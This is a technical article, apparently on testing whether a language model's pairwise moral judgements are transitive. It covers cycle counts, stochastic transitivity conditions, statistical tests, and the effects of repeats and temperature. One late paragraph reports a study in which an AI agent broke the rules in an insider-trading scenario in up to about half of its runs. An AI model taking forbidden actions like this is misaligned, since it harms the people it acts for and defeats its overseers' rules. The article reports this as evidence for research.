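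The minimum set is often not unique. With A and C reversed, the circular triad A, B, C disappears if the researcher reverses any one of its three verdicts, and the same is true of D, E, F. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 minimum sets and nine equally good rankings. The result correctly places the inconsistency in two groups of three wrongs, but it doesn't identify which verdict in each group is the odd one. *Rankability and Linear Ordering Problem* (2022) defines a fuller summary called the Slater spectrum, which gives the number of orders that contradict no verdicts, one verdict, two verdicts and so on. The spectrum starts 0, 0, 9 in this example and 0, 1 in the example with A and G reversed. A program that returns only one minimum set doesn't show this difference.

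*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that a ranking that reverses the fewest verdicts can be wrong even when the choice probabilities closely follow a single ranking. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes only whether the verdict between them is reversed, so that verdict alone decides which goes first, however differently the two items fare against all the others. The method also returns a ranking for any data, even when the judge has no ranking. If the unanimous verdicts form a cycle, Maas and colleagues advise the researcher to stop and reconsider the data or the assumption of transitivity.

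Raw counts grow with the number of items, and even the percentage of verdicts reversed can't be compared directly between sets of different sizes. Every verdict contradicts either a given order or its reverse, so one of the two contradicts at most half the verdicts, and the minimum can never exceed 50%. If a coin flip decides every pair, the average minimum is 8% of the verdicts for three items and 10% for four, but it approaches half as the number of items becomes very large. A result of 10% would be no better than chance with four items but very consistent with two hundred. No simple formula gives the maximum for every n, so there is no direct counterpart to ζ. Researchers can instead generate random verdicts on the same pairs, apply the same method and compare the results.

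### Choices among numbers, names and cities

No study appears to have computed minimum feedback arc sets for a language model's moral verdicts. The closest evidence concerns matters of taste. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had models choose between two numbers, baby names or fictional cities, using 50 wordings of the question. To measure consistency, they presented every pair once in each order and recorded an arc from the winner to the loser each time. They then used the Eades heuristic to estimate the minimum feedback arc set for the resulting graph and for 50 graphs with the same arcs pointing in random directions.

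They first combined the 50 wordings by majority vote. The resulting feedback arc sets contained 17% of the arcs for numbers, 9% for cities and 7% for names.

Results for individual wordings varied much more. For names, the sets contained between 10% and 28% of the arcs, apart from one wording that made the model choose alphabetically almost every time. For numbers, they contained between 0.2% and a third. Choices under every wording were more consistent than the random graphs. These are heuristic estimates, so the true minimums may be lower.

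These percentages include order effects as well as cycles among items. Each pair contributes two arcs, and if the model picks a different item when the options swap places, the arcs point in opposite directions and any ranking must contradict one of them. A model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. A score of 28% could therefore come from a model that switches items on 56% of pairs when the order changes, even if its other answers all fit a single ranking. Blumer and colleagues acknowledge that order effects make the individual results less consistent, but they don't report these effects separately from cycles. A researcher applying the measure to moral wrongs could separate the two by computing one feedback arc set for each option order.

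The most consistent wording for numbers was "Regarding these two numbers, which one would you put first?", and the least consistent was "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" Blumer and colleagues found that models overwhelmingly treated the first wording as a request to sort the numbers. That wording's score of 0.2% shows that the model sorts numbers reliably, but it is almost no evidence of which numbers the model prefers.

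## Testing whether choice probabilities are transitive

Triad counts and feedback arc sets describe recorded verdicts. To find out whether the choice probabilities behind those verdicts are transitive, a researcher also needs a definition of transitivity for probabilities and a test that allows for sampling error. Psychologists and economists have proposed several definitions and disagree about which a consistent judge should satisfy.

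### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Let P(xy) be the probability that a judge picks x over y, so that P(yx) = 1 − P(xy). Three definitions share a premise, that P(xy) and P(yz) are both at least one half. They differ in how large P(xz) must then be:

- Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) requires P(xz) to be at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires P(xz) to be at least the smaller of P(xy) and P(yz).
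- Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) requires P(xz) to be at least the larger of the two.

If P(xy) is 0.6 and P(yz) is 0.8, P(xz) must be at least 0.5 under WST, 0.6 under the moderate condition and 0.8 under SST. Each condition must hold for every choice of x, y and z. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, use a slightly stricter moderate condition, under which P(xz) must exceed the smaller of P(xy) and P(yz) unless all three probabilities are equal. They note that no finite amount of data can distinguish the two versions.

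WST holds exactly when the items can be ranked, possibly with ties, so that x ranks at least as high as y if and only if P(xy) is at least one half. It doesn't depend on how far the probabilities are from one half, so a judge who picks x over y and y over z 95% of the time, but x over z only 51% of the time, satisfies it.

SST can fail for reasons unrelated to cycles. He and Natenzon retell an example credited to the statistician L. J. Savage, in which a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child would always choose a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one, but still hesitates between the bicycle with the bell and the pony. SST would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time. Similarly, a model might always judge stealing $105 to be worse than stealing $100, but judge each theft to be worse than a cruel insult about half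 the time.

Experiments on non-moral choices show the same pattern. In one that He and Natenzon describe, prison inmates judged which of two rectangles was larger. They picked the largest of three rectangles 85% of the time against one of similar shape, but only 67% of the time against one of a different shape, although the two smaller rectangles had equal areas. These results violate SST and satisfy the moderate condition. The mating choices of female túngara frogs do too. The frogs preferred call B to call A in 63% of trials, A to C in 84%, and B to C in 69%.

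### Scores plus noise

Single-scale models give each item one score and treat variation in the answers as noise. The best known is the Bradley–Terry model, in which every item has a positive score s and

P(xy) = s(x) / (s(x) + s(y)).

If three wrongs have scores of 4, 2 and 1, the model gives probabilities of 2/3 for choosing the first over the second, 2/3 for the second over the third, and 4/5 for the first over the third. Each probability depends only on the difference between the logarithms of the two scores.

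In Thurstone's 1927 model, each item has an average value, but the value the judge perceives varies slightly each time, following a normal distribution. The judge picks the item with the larger perceived value. If this variation is independent and equally large for every item, the probability of picking one item over another again depends only on the difference between their averages.

Bradley–Terry and equal-noise Thurstone models both imply strong stochastic transitivity (SST). If x scores above y and y above z, the gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. A larger gap means a higher choice probability, so the probability of choosing x over z is at least as high as that of choosing x over y or y over z.

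This argument fails if some items are noisier than others. Suppose wrongs A, B and C have average values of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. The judge almost always picks A over B, because their values hardly vary. C's value varies so much that the judge picks B over C with probability 0.63 and A over C with probability 0.75. SST would require the probability of picking A over C to be almost 1.

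These probabilities still satisfy the moderate condition, since 0.75 is above 0.63. He and Natenzon show that every Thurstone model with normal noise satisfies it, even if the noise is correlated between items, provided no two items are perfectly correlated. In such models, the probability depends on the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation of the difference in perceived values. That standard deviation behaves like a distance, so the distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. The difference in averages between x and z is exactly the sum of the other two differences. The ratio for x and z therefore cannot be below both of the other ratios.

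A failure of strong stochastic transitivity (SST) is evidence against the items lying on one scale with equal noise, but the items may still have a clear ranking. This affects how to interpret the results of Chawla and colleagues, who measure how far a model's choices in moral comparisons fall short of SST.

### Drawing from several rankings

In the mixture-of-orders model, by contrast, answers vary because the judge has several rankings, draws one at random for each question, and answers according to it without error. P(xy) is then the total probability of the rankings that place x above y.

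Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate this with a student who repeatedly offers an adviser two places to meet. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Overall, the adviser picks the alumni center over the library two times out of three, the library over the coffee shop two times out of three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two times out of three. This pattern violates WST and looks irrational, but every choice is consistent with that day's ranking by distance.

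The same arithmetic produces Condorcet's voting paradox, in which three voters each have a consistent ranking but majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. A language model could produce the same kind of cycle if it judged each pair of wrongs by harm, disrespect or disloyalty, chosen at random, and these criteria ranked the wrongs in suitably different orders.

A mixture cannot produce every set of probabilities, however. Any ranking that places x above y and y above z must place x above z. If the judge draws rankings with x above y 90% of the time, and rankings with y above z 90% of the time, at least 80% of the draws must do both. P(xz) must therefore be at least 0.8. In general,

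P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality, and it must hold for every choice of three items in every order. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of an adviser whose probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. These satisfy WST, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is above the limit of 1, so no mixture of rankings could produce these probabilities.

Neither WST nor the mixture condition implies the other, as Wasson and colleagues show with two examples:

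| P(xy), P(yz), P(xz) | WST | P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.5 | Holds | 1.5 | Impossible |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | Fails | 0.8 | Possible |

In the first row, a judge who always ranks x above y and y above z would have to rank x above z every time. In the second row, the more likely verdicts form a cycle, but the margins are small enough that a mixture of rankings could produce them.

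The moderate condition does imply the triangle inequalities. If P(xz) is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, subtracting it from their sum leaves at most the larger one, which cannot exceed 1. The reverse cycle passes too, because P(xy) and P(yz) already add up to at least 1. The models and conditions are therefore related as follows:

| Model | WST | Moderate | SST | Triangle inequalities |
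|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, or Thurstone with equal noise | Always | Always | Always | Always |
| Thurstone with unequal noise | Always | Always | Can fail | Always |
| Mixture of orders | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Always |

### Why the triangle inequalities stop being enough at six items

If choice probabilities over five or fewer items satisfy every triangle inequality, some mixture of rankings could have produced them. With six or more items, there may be no such mixture, because each triangle inequality covers only three items, while a single mixture of complete rankings has to account for every pair.

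Suppose a judge compares three lesser wrongs, a, b and c, with three graver ones, A, B and C. It picks either option with equal probability when both come from the same group, or when the pair is a and A, b and B, or c and C. In every other comparison it always picks the graver wrong. These choice probabilities satisfy every triangle inequality. A violation here would require the judge to always pick some x over y and always pick y over some z. Then y would have to be a lesser wrong, because it always loses to x, and no lesser wrong always wins a comparison.

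No mixture of rankings can produce these answers. Every ranking must place A above b and B above a, because the judge is certain about those pairs. If a ranking also placed a above A and b above B, it would have a above A, A above b, b above B and B above a, which is a cycle. Each ranking can therefore place at most one lesser wrong above its graver partner, so the probabilities of the three upsets can add up to at most 1, but the judge's add up to 1.5.

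The number of conditions grows very quickly with the number of items. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, report that for five items there are 20 triangle inequalities, plus the requirement that every probability lies between 0 and 1. There are 910 inequalities in all for six items, 87,472 for seven, and at least 488 million for eight. A researcher with seven items can avoid checking every inequality by having a computer search for weights on the 5,040 possible rankings that reproduce all 21 choice probabilities.

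### Which condition to test

Amos Tversky used WST in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), the study that made this kind of testing famous, and argued that inconsistency alone could not explain violations of it. Regenwetter and colleagues disagree, because a judge who is consistent at every moment can violate WST by switching between rankings. They also object that WST ignores the size of each majority, and recommend testing the mixture condition instead.

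Their argument convincingly explains what can be inferred about the judge from a violation. It matters less to someone who wants one ranking of patients or wrongs from a language model. If WST fails, any ranking must contradict the more likely verdict on at least one pair, whether the cause is a mixture of sensible rankings or plain confusion. If WST holds but the mixture condition fails, some ranking agrees with the more likely verdict on every pair, but random switching between rankings cannot explain the model's departures from it.

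The mixture condition is also stricter than WST for small sets. If every combination of choice probabilities were equally likely, 75% of combinations for three items would satisfy WST and 67% would satisfy the mixture condition. For five items, about 12% would satisfy WST, about 5% would satisfy the mixture condition, and about 3% would satisfy both.

### Why counting violations is not a test

Counting the triads that violate the chosen condition can be badly misleading when the choice probabilities are estimated from repeated answers, because the count does not reflect how large the violations are compared with sampling error.

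Regenwetter and colleagues compare the problem to flipping ten coins 20 times each. If all ten land heads slightly more or less than ten times, every coin departs from an even split, but there is no reason to think any is biased. If nine split evenly and one lands heads all 20 times, only one coin departs from an even split, but the evidence that it is biased is overwhelming.

The same thing happened when they reanalysed Tversky's data on choices between gambles. One student's proportions violated six of the 20 triangle inequalities, but a proper test gave a p-value of 0.34. Another student's proportions violated only one, but the p-value was lower, at 0.20.

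Counting circular triads in separate rounds of answers is no better a test. In their own experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues found two sets of answers that significantly violated the mixture condition, one with 29 circular triads and the other with 46. Twelve sets that did not significantly violate it had more than 29.

Ties make the problem worse. Suppose a model is equally likely to pick either item in all three pairs of a triad. These probabilities satisfy every condition above, but with an odd number of repeats, the majority verdicts will form a cycle a quarter of the time, whether the researcher asks each question 5 times or 5,001 times. More repeats bring the observed proportions closer to one half, but each still falls on one side of it.

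These problems affect published results. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a brain-imaging study, used a descriptive index to identify people with intransitive preferences. In a commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) argued that the index had no basis in any model of choice, and reclassified the participants by testing WST and the mixture condition.

### Tests that assume transitivity

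The classical tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis. Tversky's experiment used five gambles with prizes of $4 to $5. Tversky ran a trial session with 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who seemed most likely to choose intransitively. They compared each of the ten pairs of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering earlier answers.

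Tversky used a likelihood-ratio test, which asks how much less probable the observed answers become if transitivity has to hold. The steps are:

1. Calculate the probability of the data when each choice probability equals the observed proportion, which is the best possible fit.
2. Calculate it again with the choice probabilities that fit best among those satisfying WST. Tversky did this by replacing each offending proportion with one half.
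3. Take twice the difference between the logarithms of the two results. A large value is evidence against WST.

Tversky compared the statistic with an ordinary chi-square distribution and rejected WST at the 5% level for five of the eight students.

The ordinary chi-square was the wrong distribution because it applies when a hypothesis fixes probabilities at exact values, and weak stochastic transitivity only sets limits on them. If the hypothesis requires a probability of at least one half and its true value is exactly one half, the observed proportion falls on the permitted side about half the time, and the statistic is then zero. The correct distribution is chi-bar-square, a weighted average of chi-square distributions with different degrees of freedom. The weights depend on the shape of the permitted region near the best-fitting probabilities.

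Iverson and Falmagne made this correction in 1985, and only one of Tversky's violations remained significant. Few researchers noticed. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the same kind of test to the mixture condition. If the observed proportions satisfy all the inequalities, the model fits perfectly. If they don't, a computer finds the closest probabilities that do, and the statistic measures how much worse those probabilities fit the data. Six of Tversky's eight students had proportions that no mixture could match exactly, but the violation was clearly significant for only one.

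They then repeated the experiment with 18 students who had not been screened for intransitivity. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of five gambles, which gave 54 sets of answers. In their 2010 article, they tested both conditions on these data. Of the 54 sets, 34 satisfied both conditions exactly, three significantly violated WST, and two significantly violated the mixture condition. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about three significant violations of each.

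Two common shortcuts are flawed even with the right distribution. Testing each pair separately for a probability above one half produces too many false positives, and the usual correction for multiple tests leaves little chance of detecting anything. Testing only the cycle that the researcher expected ignores the others, and five items can form 20 different circular triads.

Failing to reject transitivity doesn't establish it, because with few repeats even a badly inconsistent judge may pass. Regenwetter and colleagues checked for this by simulating 1,000 judges whose choice probabilities violated the mixture condition, with 20 answers per pair, and their test detected 76.6% of them. That is reassuring for their experiment, but they drew the violations at random from all the probabilities that violate the condition, and a small violation would be harder to detect.

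### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two models predicted the data, here one that must satisfy a transitivity condition and one that allows any choice probabilities, so it can provide evidence for or against transitivity. Song and colleagues, who studied language models choosing between gambles, count a Bayes factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive. They calculated 600 Bayes factors for WST and the mixture condition and found only 11 violations.

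If all combinations of probabilities are equally likely under the unrestricted model before the data are seen, the Bayes factor is the probability that the condition holds given the data, divided by its probability before the data.

The number of items limits how strongly the data can support WST. Three items satisfy WST 75% of the time before any data, so the Bayes factor can never exceed 1/0.75, or 1.33, even with a million perfectly consistent answers. The limit is 2.67 for four items, still below the 3.16 threshold for substantial evidence, and 8.5 for five. Reaching that threshold therefore requires at least five items, and Song and colleagues' sets of five gambles meet this minimum.

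The result also depends on which models the researcher compares. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a 2005 Bayesian reanalysis of Tversky's data that favoured his original conclusion over the corrected one. They object that the models it compared did not include a mixture of rankings.

### A test that can establish WST

*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the hypotheses of the classical test. Its null hypothesis is that weak stochastic transitivity (WST) fails, so rejecting it is evidence that WST holds.

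The statistic measures how far the data are from the nearest violation. Suppose a model has compared every pair K times, and its majority verdicts in one triad rank A first, B second and C third. We can turn this ranking into a cycle either by reversing the verdict on A and C, or by reversing the other two verdicts, which gives B over A, A over C and C over B.

For a pair in which one item won a proportion p of the comparisons, the cost of bringing the verdict to an even split is

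D = 2K × [p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))],

where ln is the natural logarithm. D is 0 for an even split and grows with both the margin and the number of comparisons. The statistic for the triad is the cheaper of the two routes, which means the smaller of D(AC) and D(AB) + D(BC). If the majority verdicts already form a cycle, it is 0. The overall statistic T is the lowest value for any triad.

The test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if T exceeds about 4.23. The critical value is 2.95 at the 10% level and 7.29 at the 1% level. All three values come from a chi-bar-square distribution and are approximations for large K.

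Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C in 60 of 100 trials each. Then

D = 200 × (0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8) = 4.03

for every pair. Reversing A and C costs 4.03, while reversing the other two verdicts costs 8.05, so T is 4.03. This is below 4.23, and the data do not establish WST.

The other methods give different results for the same data. A classical test finds a perfect fit because the proportions satisfy WST. With equal prior weight on all combinations of probabilities, the posterior probability of WST is about 0.98, but the Bayes factor is only 1.30, which counts as inconclusive. These results don't contradict each other because they measure different things, so saying that a model "passed" is unclear without naming the method.

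If A beat C 61 times instead of 60, T would rise to 4.88 and establish WST. The other two pairs can have smaller margins because both would have to be reversed to create a cycle. With 61 wins for A over C, 58 wins each for A over B and B over C would be enough.

The test is also demanding. If the true probability is 0.60 for every pair, A will win at least 61 of 100 comparisons with C only about 46% of the time, so the test will usually fail to establish WST even though it holds. With 20 repeats, the number Tversky used, the formula requires at least 15 wins for A over C, though the approximation behind that threshold may be inaccurate for so few repeats.

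Testing more triads does not increase the risk of a false positive here, as it normally would, because the test rejects only if every triad passes. Toyoda proves that the largest possible false positive rate is the same for any number of items as for three.

Toyoda checked the test in simulations with 3, 10 and 15 items, 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, and 2,000 repetitions of each set-up. In the hardest case, where two of the three probabilities in a triad are exactly one half, the false positive rate stayed close to 5%. The rate for a procedure published by Haddenhorst and colleagues in 2021 was far above 5% and grew with the number of comparisons. That procedure assumes that no probability is too close to one half, so its guarantee doesn't cover this case. When the probabilities formed a clear cycle, with margins of 60 to 40, neither method wrongly established WST in any of the 2,000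 repetitions.

Toyoda also simulated models that satisfy WST, in which every higher-ranked item beats every lower-ranked one with probability 0.55, 0.60 or 0.65. Both methods generally detected WST more often as this probability and the number of comparisons increased. The older procedure usually did better at 0.55. Toyoda's test improved faster with more comparisons at 0.65, especially with 15 items.

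The test cannot establish WST when three items are exactly tied, no matter how many comparisons are made. If both items in each pair are equally likely to be chosen, WST holds, but the smallest change in these probabilities could produce a cycle. Such ties could easily occur among wrongs of similar severity. The test also needs the same number of comparisons for every pair. Toyoda leaves incomplete data and a similar test for SST to future work.

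### When repeated answers are independent

All these tests assume that the answers are independent and identically distributed. The choice probability for a given pair must stay the same each time the question is asked, and no answer may affect another, whether to the same question or a different one.

It is hard to guarantee that a person's repeated answers are independent, because people remember earlier answers, get tired and change their minds. Researchers mix in other questions to reduce these effects, but the independence assumption remains controversial. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) disputes Regenwetter and colleagues' assumption that a person draws a fresh ranking at random for each choice. If someone keeps the same ranking for a whole session, 20 answers contain much less information than 20 independent draws.

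A language model with no memory of its earlier answers comes much closer to meeting the assumption if the researcher keeps the model version, prompt and settings fixed. Song and colleagues ran their trials one at a time in this way.

Their design can still produce dependent answers. They set the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, before each trial and used the same ten seeds throughout. Trials on different pairs therefore used the same random numbers, which can make the answers correlated even though the model has no memory of earlier trials. Using a new seed for every trial avoids this. At temperature 0, a hundred repeats provide no more evidence about the choice probability than one does.

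Pooling answers from different prompts violates the other half of the assumption, that every answer comes from the same probability. Suppose that with the options in one order, a model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 60%, which fits the ranking A, B, C. With the options swapped, the figures are 40%, 70% and 20%, which fits the ranking B, C, A. The pooled figures are 65%, 65% and 40%, so the more likely verdicts form a cycle even though neither order produces one by itself.

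Pooling cannot cause a false violation of the mixture condition in this way, because an average of two mixtures of rankings is also a mixture of rankings. But it can hide a real violation. It is safer to test each option order and wording separately, which requires collecting enough repeats for each.

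## How repeats and temperature change the cycle rate

The same model, with the same choice probabilities, can have a triad cycle rate of 24%, 2% or zero, depending on how many times the researcher asks each question and at what temperature. Both effects follow from one formula. Unless a study is named, the rates below are original calculations that assume particular choice probabilities and independent answers.

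### One verdict per pair

Three verdicts on A, B and C form a cycle if they all run one way round the circle or all run the other way. With one sampled verdict per pair, the chance of a circular triad is therefore

P(AB) × P(BC) × P(CA) + P(BA) × P(CB) × P(AC).

Suppose the model's probabilities fit the order A, B, C, and the model picks the higher-ranked item of each pair 60% of the time. C then beats A with probability 0.4, and the chance of a cycle is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Now suppose the probabilities form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A at 0.6 each. The chance of a cycle is then 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28.

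One case has a clear ranking and the other has none, yet their cycle rates are almost the same, and the 25% rate that coin flips produce lies between them. A researcher who only counted cycles would need about 730 rounds of verdicts on the triad, or 2,190 questions, to have an 80% chance of telling 28% from 24% at the 5% level.

The formula is easier to reason with if each probability is written as one half plus a margin. Call the margins a, b and c, going round the circle from A over B to B over C to C over A. Most of the terms cancel, and the chance of a cycle becomes

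1/4 + ab + bc + ca.

If the probabilities form a cycle, all three margins are positive and the rate is above 25%. The rate can also exceed 25% when the probabilities don't form a cycle. For example, if A always beats B, B always beats C, and A and C each beat the other half the time, half of all rounds produce a cycle even though weak stochastic transitivity (WST) holds.

Stricter conditions lower the maximum cycle rate. Under moderate stochastic transitivity, which every Bradley–Terry model satisfies, c is negative and its absolute value is at least the smaller of a and b, so the rate cannot exceed 25%. In a mixture of orders, the three margins sum to at most one half, which caps the rate at one third. The adviser who picks the nearer of two meeting places, with three probabilities of two thirds, reaches that cap. An average rate clearly above 25% is therefore evidence against a single scale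 with equal noise, but a rate below 25% is compatible with almost any explanation.

### Majority votes over repeated answers

Asking each question K times changes the expected cycle rate only if the researcher combines the answers before counting cycles. Counting the circular triads in each round and averaging over the K rounds gives a more precise estimate of the same 24% or 28%. Taking the majority verdict on each pair before counting gives a different rate, because the majority is more likely than a single answer to favor the option the model chooses more often. For a pair that splits 60–40, the majority favors that option 75% of the time with 11 answers and 98% of the time with 101. With these figures, the formula gives the following rates.

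| Choice probabilities in the triad | K = 1 | K = 11 | K = 101 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit one order, every pair 60–40 | 24.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Form a cycle, every pair 60–40 | 28.0% | 44.3% | 93.9% | 100% |
| A over B and B over C 60–40, A and C tied | 26.0% | 31.4% | 48.0% | 50% |

The first two triads are easy to tell apart with 101 repeats, which take 303 questions instead of 2,190. Eleven repeats are not enough for a single triad.

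WST holds for the triad in the last row, but more repeats raise the cycle rate, because the majorities for A over B and B over C become reliable while the majority for the tied pair is still random. In a long list of moral wrongs, some pairs are probably close to tied, so the majority-vote cycle rate need not approach zero with more repeats, even if the model has a ranking.

Even pairs that are not exact ties need many answers if they split close to 50–50. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, a 70–30 pair needs about 15 answers, a 60–40 pair about 65, a 55–45 pair about 270 and a 51–49 pair about 6,800. The number grows with the inverse square of the margin because random variation in the observed split shrinks only with the square root of K.

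When K is even, the answers for a pair can tie. If the model picks one item 60% of the time, ten answers split 5 to 5 about 20% of the time, and the reported cycle rate then depends on whether the researcher breaks ties at random, drops the pair or favours one of the items.

### Stored verdicts and fresh ones

A researcher can ask about each pair once and reuse the verdict in every triad that contains the pair, or ask all three questions afresh for each triad. Both designs have the same expected cycle rate, because the formula applies to each triad separately. They differ in how much the result varies between runs.

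Suppose a model ranks fifty wrongs and picks the higher-ranked one in each pair with probability 0.9. Each triad then has a 9% chance of being circular. With fresh verdicts, the 19,600 triads are independent, and the standard deviation of the cycle rate is 0.20 percentage points. With stored verdicts it is 0.86 points, about four times as large. The extra variation comes from unlikely verdicts between wrongs far apart in the ranking. A stored verdict that puts the least bad wrong above the worst affects 48 triads, while a fresh one affects only the triad being tested.

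Stored verdicts are still the better use of money. They take 1,225 questions, while the fresh design takes 58,800. Using those 58,800 questions for 48 complete tournaments and averaging their rates would reduce the standard deviation to 0.12 points. In the fresh design, the same pair can also have different winners in different triads, so the verdicts don't form a tournament and the win-count formula doesn't apply.

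Treating the triads of one tournament as independent can make the error bar too narrow. In this example it would be about 0.4 points either side of the estimate, instead of the correct 1.7 or so. A check against random verdicts would not reveal the mistake, because the two designs have the same variance for coin flips.

### What temperature does to the rate

Temperature raises the odds between two single-token answers to the power 1/T because the software divides the model's raw score for every token by T. The logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, equals the difference between the two scores, so it is divided by T as well:

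log-odds at temperature T = (log-odds at temperature 1) / T.

Applying this to the two 60–40 triads gives these rates for one verdict per pair.

| Temperature | Split on each pair | Probabilities fit an order | Probabilities form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55–45 | 24.7% | 25.8% |
| 1 | 60–40 | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| 0.5 | 69–31 | 21.3% | 36.1% |
| 0.25 | 84–16 | 13.8% | 58.7% |
| 0.1 | 98–2 | 1.7% | 95.0% |
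| 0 | 100–0 | 0% | 100% |

As the temperature rises, the verdict on every pair approaches a coin flip, and both triads' cycle rates approach 25%. As it falls, the rates move apart, much as they do with more repeats. One verdict per pair at a temperature of 0.1 separates the two triads about as well as the majority of 101 verdicts per pair at a temperature of 1.

For single-token answers, one tournament at temperature 0 shows which triads violate weak stochastic transitivity (WST), apart from exact ties, but it doesn't measure the margins. Intermediate temperatures can also save money by reducing the number of answers needed. At temperature 0.5, a 60–40 pair becomes a 69–31 pair, and about 15 answers give the same reliability as 65 at temperature 1.

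So low temperatures also make a model with a ranking look more consistent than its users may find it. Users at a temperature of 1 get the 60–40 split in answers, regardless of the cycle rate a study measured at 0.1.

### Which transitivity tests depend on temperature

Dividing the log-odds by a temperature T above 0 never moves a probability across one half and never changes which of two probabilities is larger. Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) depends only on which side of one half each probability falls. Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) and the moderate condition also depend on which probabilities are larger. All three therefore give the same result at every temperature above 0. A Bradley–Terry model also remains a Bradley–Terry model, with the gaps between its log-scores divided by T.

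SST failures can disappear at temperature 0. If the probabilities fit an order, however unevenly, all the verdicts become certain and SST holds automatically. Temperature-0 verdicts can therefore show an SST failure only if WST fails too.

Other published measures do change with temperature. Wasson and colleagues tested a stricter version of WST, the high certainty model, which requires the choice on every pair to agree with a single order with probability at least 0.9. To meet that threshold when sampled at a temperature of 0.5, a pair needs a probability of at least 0.75 at a temperature of 1. The probability needed at a temperature of 1 is only 0.555 if the model is sampled at 0.1, but 0.988 if it is sampled at 2. Whether a language model counts as "highly certain" therefore depends partly on the sampling temperature. Wasson and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which is a natural reference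 point, though a user may never encounter it.

Temperature also changes the size of an SST deficit, the amount by which P(AC) falls short of the larger of P(AB) and P(BC). Take a triad with P(AB) and P(BC) at 0.7 and P(AC) at 0.6 when the temperature is 1. The deficit is 0.05 at a temperature of 2, 0.10 at 1, 0.15 at 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.1. As the temperature falls, the deficit first grows because the probabilities move apart, then shrinks because they all approach 1. Chawla and colleagues, who measure the average deficit over many triads, sampled each model at the default temperature in its configuration. If those defaults differ, the models' deficits are measured on different scales. This affects their significance tests less, because each test compares a model with simulated answers fitted to that model's own data.

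Changing the temperature can switch the mixture condition from pass to fail or from fail to pass. The cyclic 60–40 triad fits a mixture of orders at a temperature of 1, but below a temperature of about 0.585 its probabilities exceed two thirds and no mixture can produce them. The student's adviser example, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, fails at a temperature of 1 and passes at 2. Any set of choice probabilities passes at a high enough temperature, because a mixture of orders can produce every set of probabilities close enough to one half. A pass or failure therefore applies only to the temperature tested, and a pass means little if that temperature isn't reported.

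### When the model reasons first

All of this assumes that the answer is the first token. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, temperature also changes that reasoning, and the formula no longer applies.

Changing the temperature can reverse a model's preferred answer when the model gives an argument before answering. Suppose a model compares the interruption of the mayor's speech with the insult about the bulldog, and its first words commit it to one of three arguments. An argument about disrespect for authority has probability 0.4 and leads it to pick the interruption as worse. Arguments about hurt feelings and cruelty each have probability 0.3 and lead it to pick the insult. At temperature 1, the model picks the insult 60% of the time. At temperature 0, it always starts with the most likely argument and so picks the interruption. The preferred answer reverses at a temperature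 of about 0.41. Dividing the log-odds of a single-token answer by the temperature could never cause this reversal.

So a temperature-0 tournament from a reasoning model doesn't show whether weak stochastic transitivity holds at temperature 1. Reading the answer token's probability after the reasoning doesn't show this either. In the example, that probability is always 0 or 1, because the uncertainty is in which argument the model writes. Estimating the choice probability requires sampling new reasoning for every repeat.

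*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports a similarly irregular effect of temperature on moral choices, though in an AI agent facing an insider-trading scenario rather than in pairwise comparisons. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0, 53.3% at 0.6, and less often than that at higher temperatures. In a single-token choice between two options, raising the temperature could only move the rate of a minority answer closer to 50%, so the rate could not rise and then fall. Repeated sets of 300 runs at a fixed temperature differed by 3 to 10 percentage points, so noise may explain some of the movement but not the tenfold increase. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused to break the rules at every temperature, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

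Whether reasoning makes moral choices more or less transitive is an open question. Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off in every model and say that a comparison with reasoning models could settle it. The available evidence is non-moral or indirect:

- *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested models that judge which of two texts is better. Their pairwise rankings were less transitive when they reasoned first, even though the reasoning made them more accurate.
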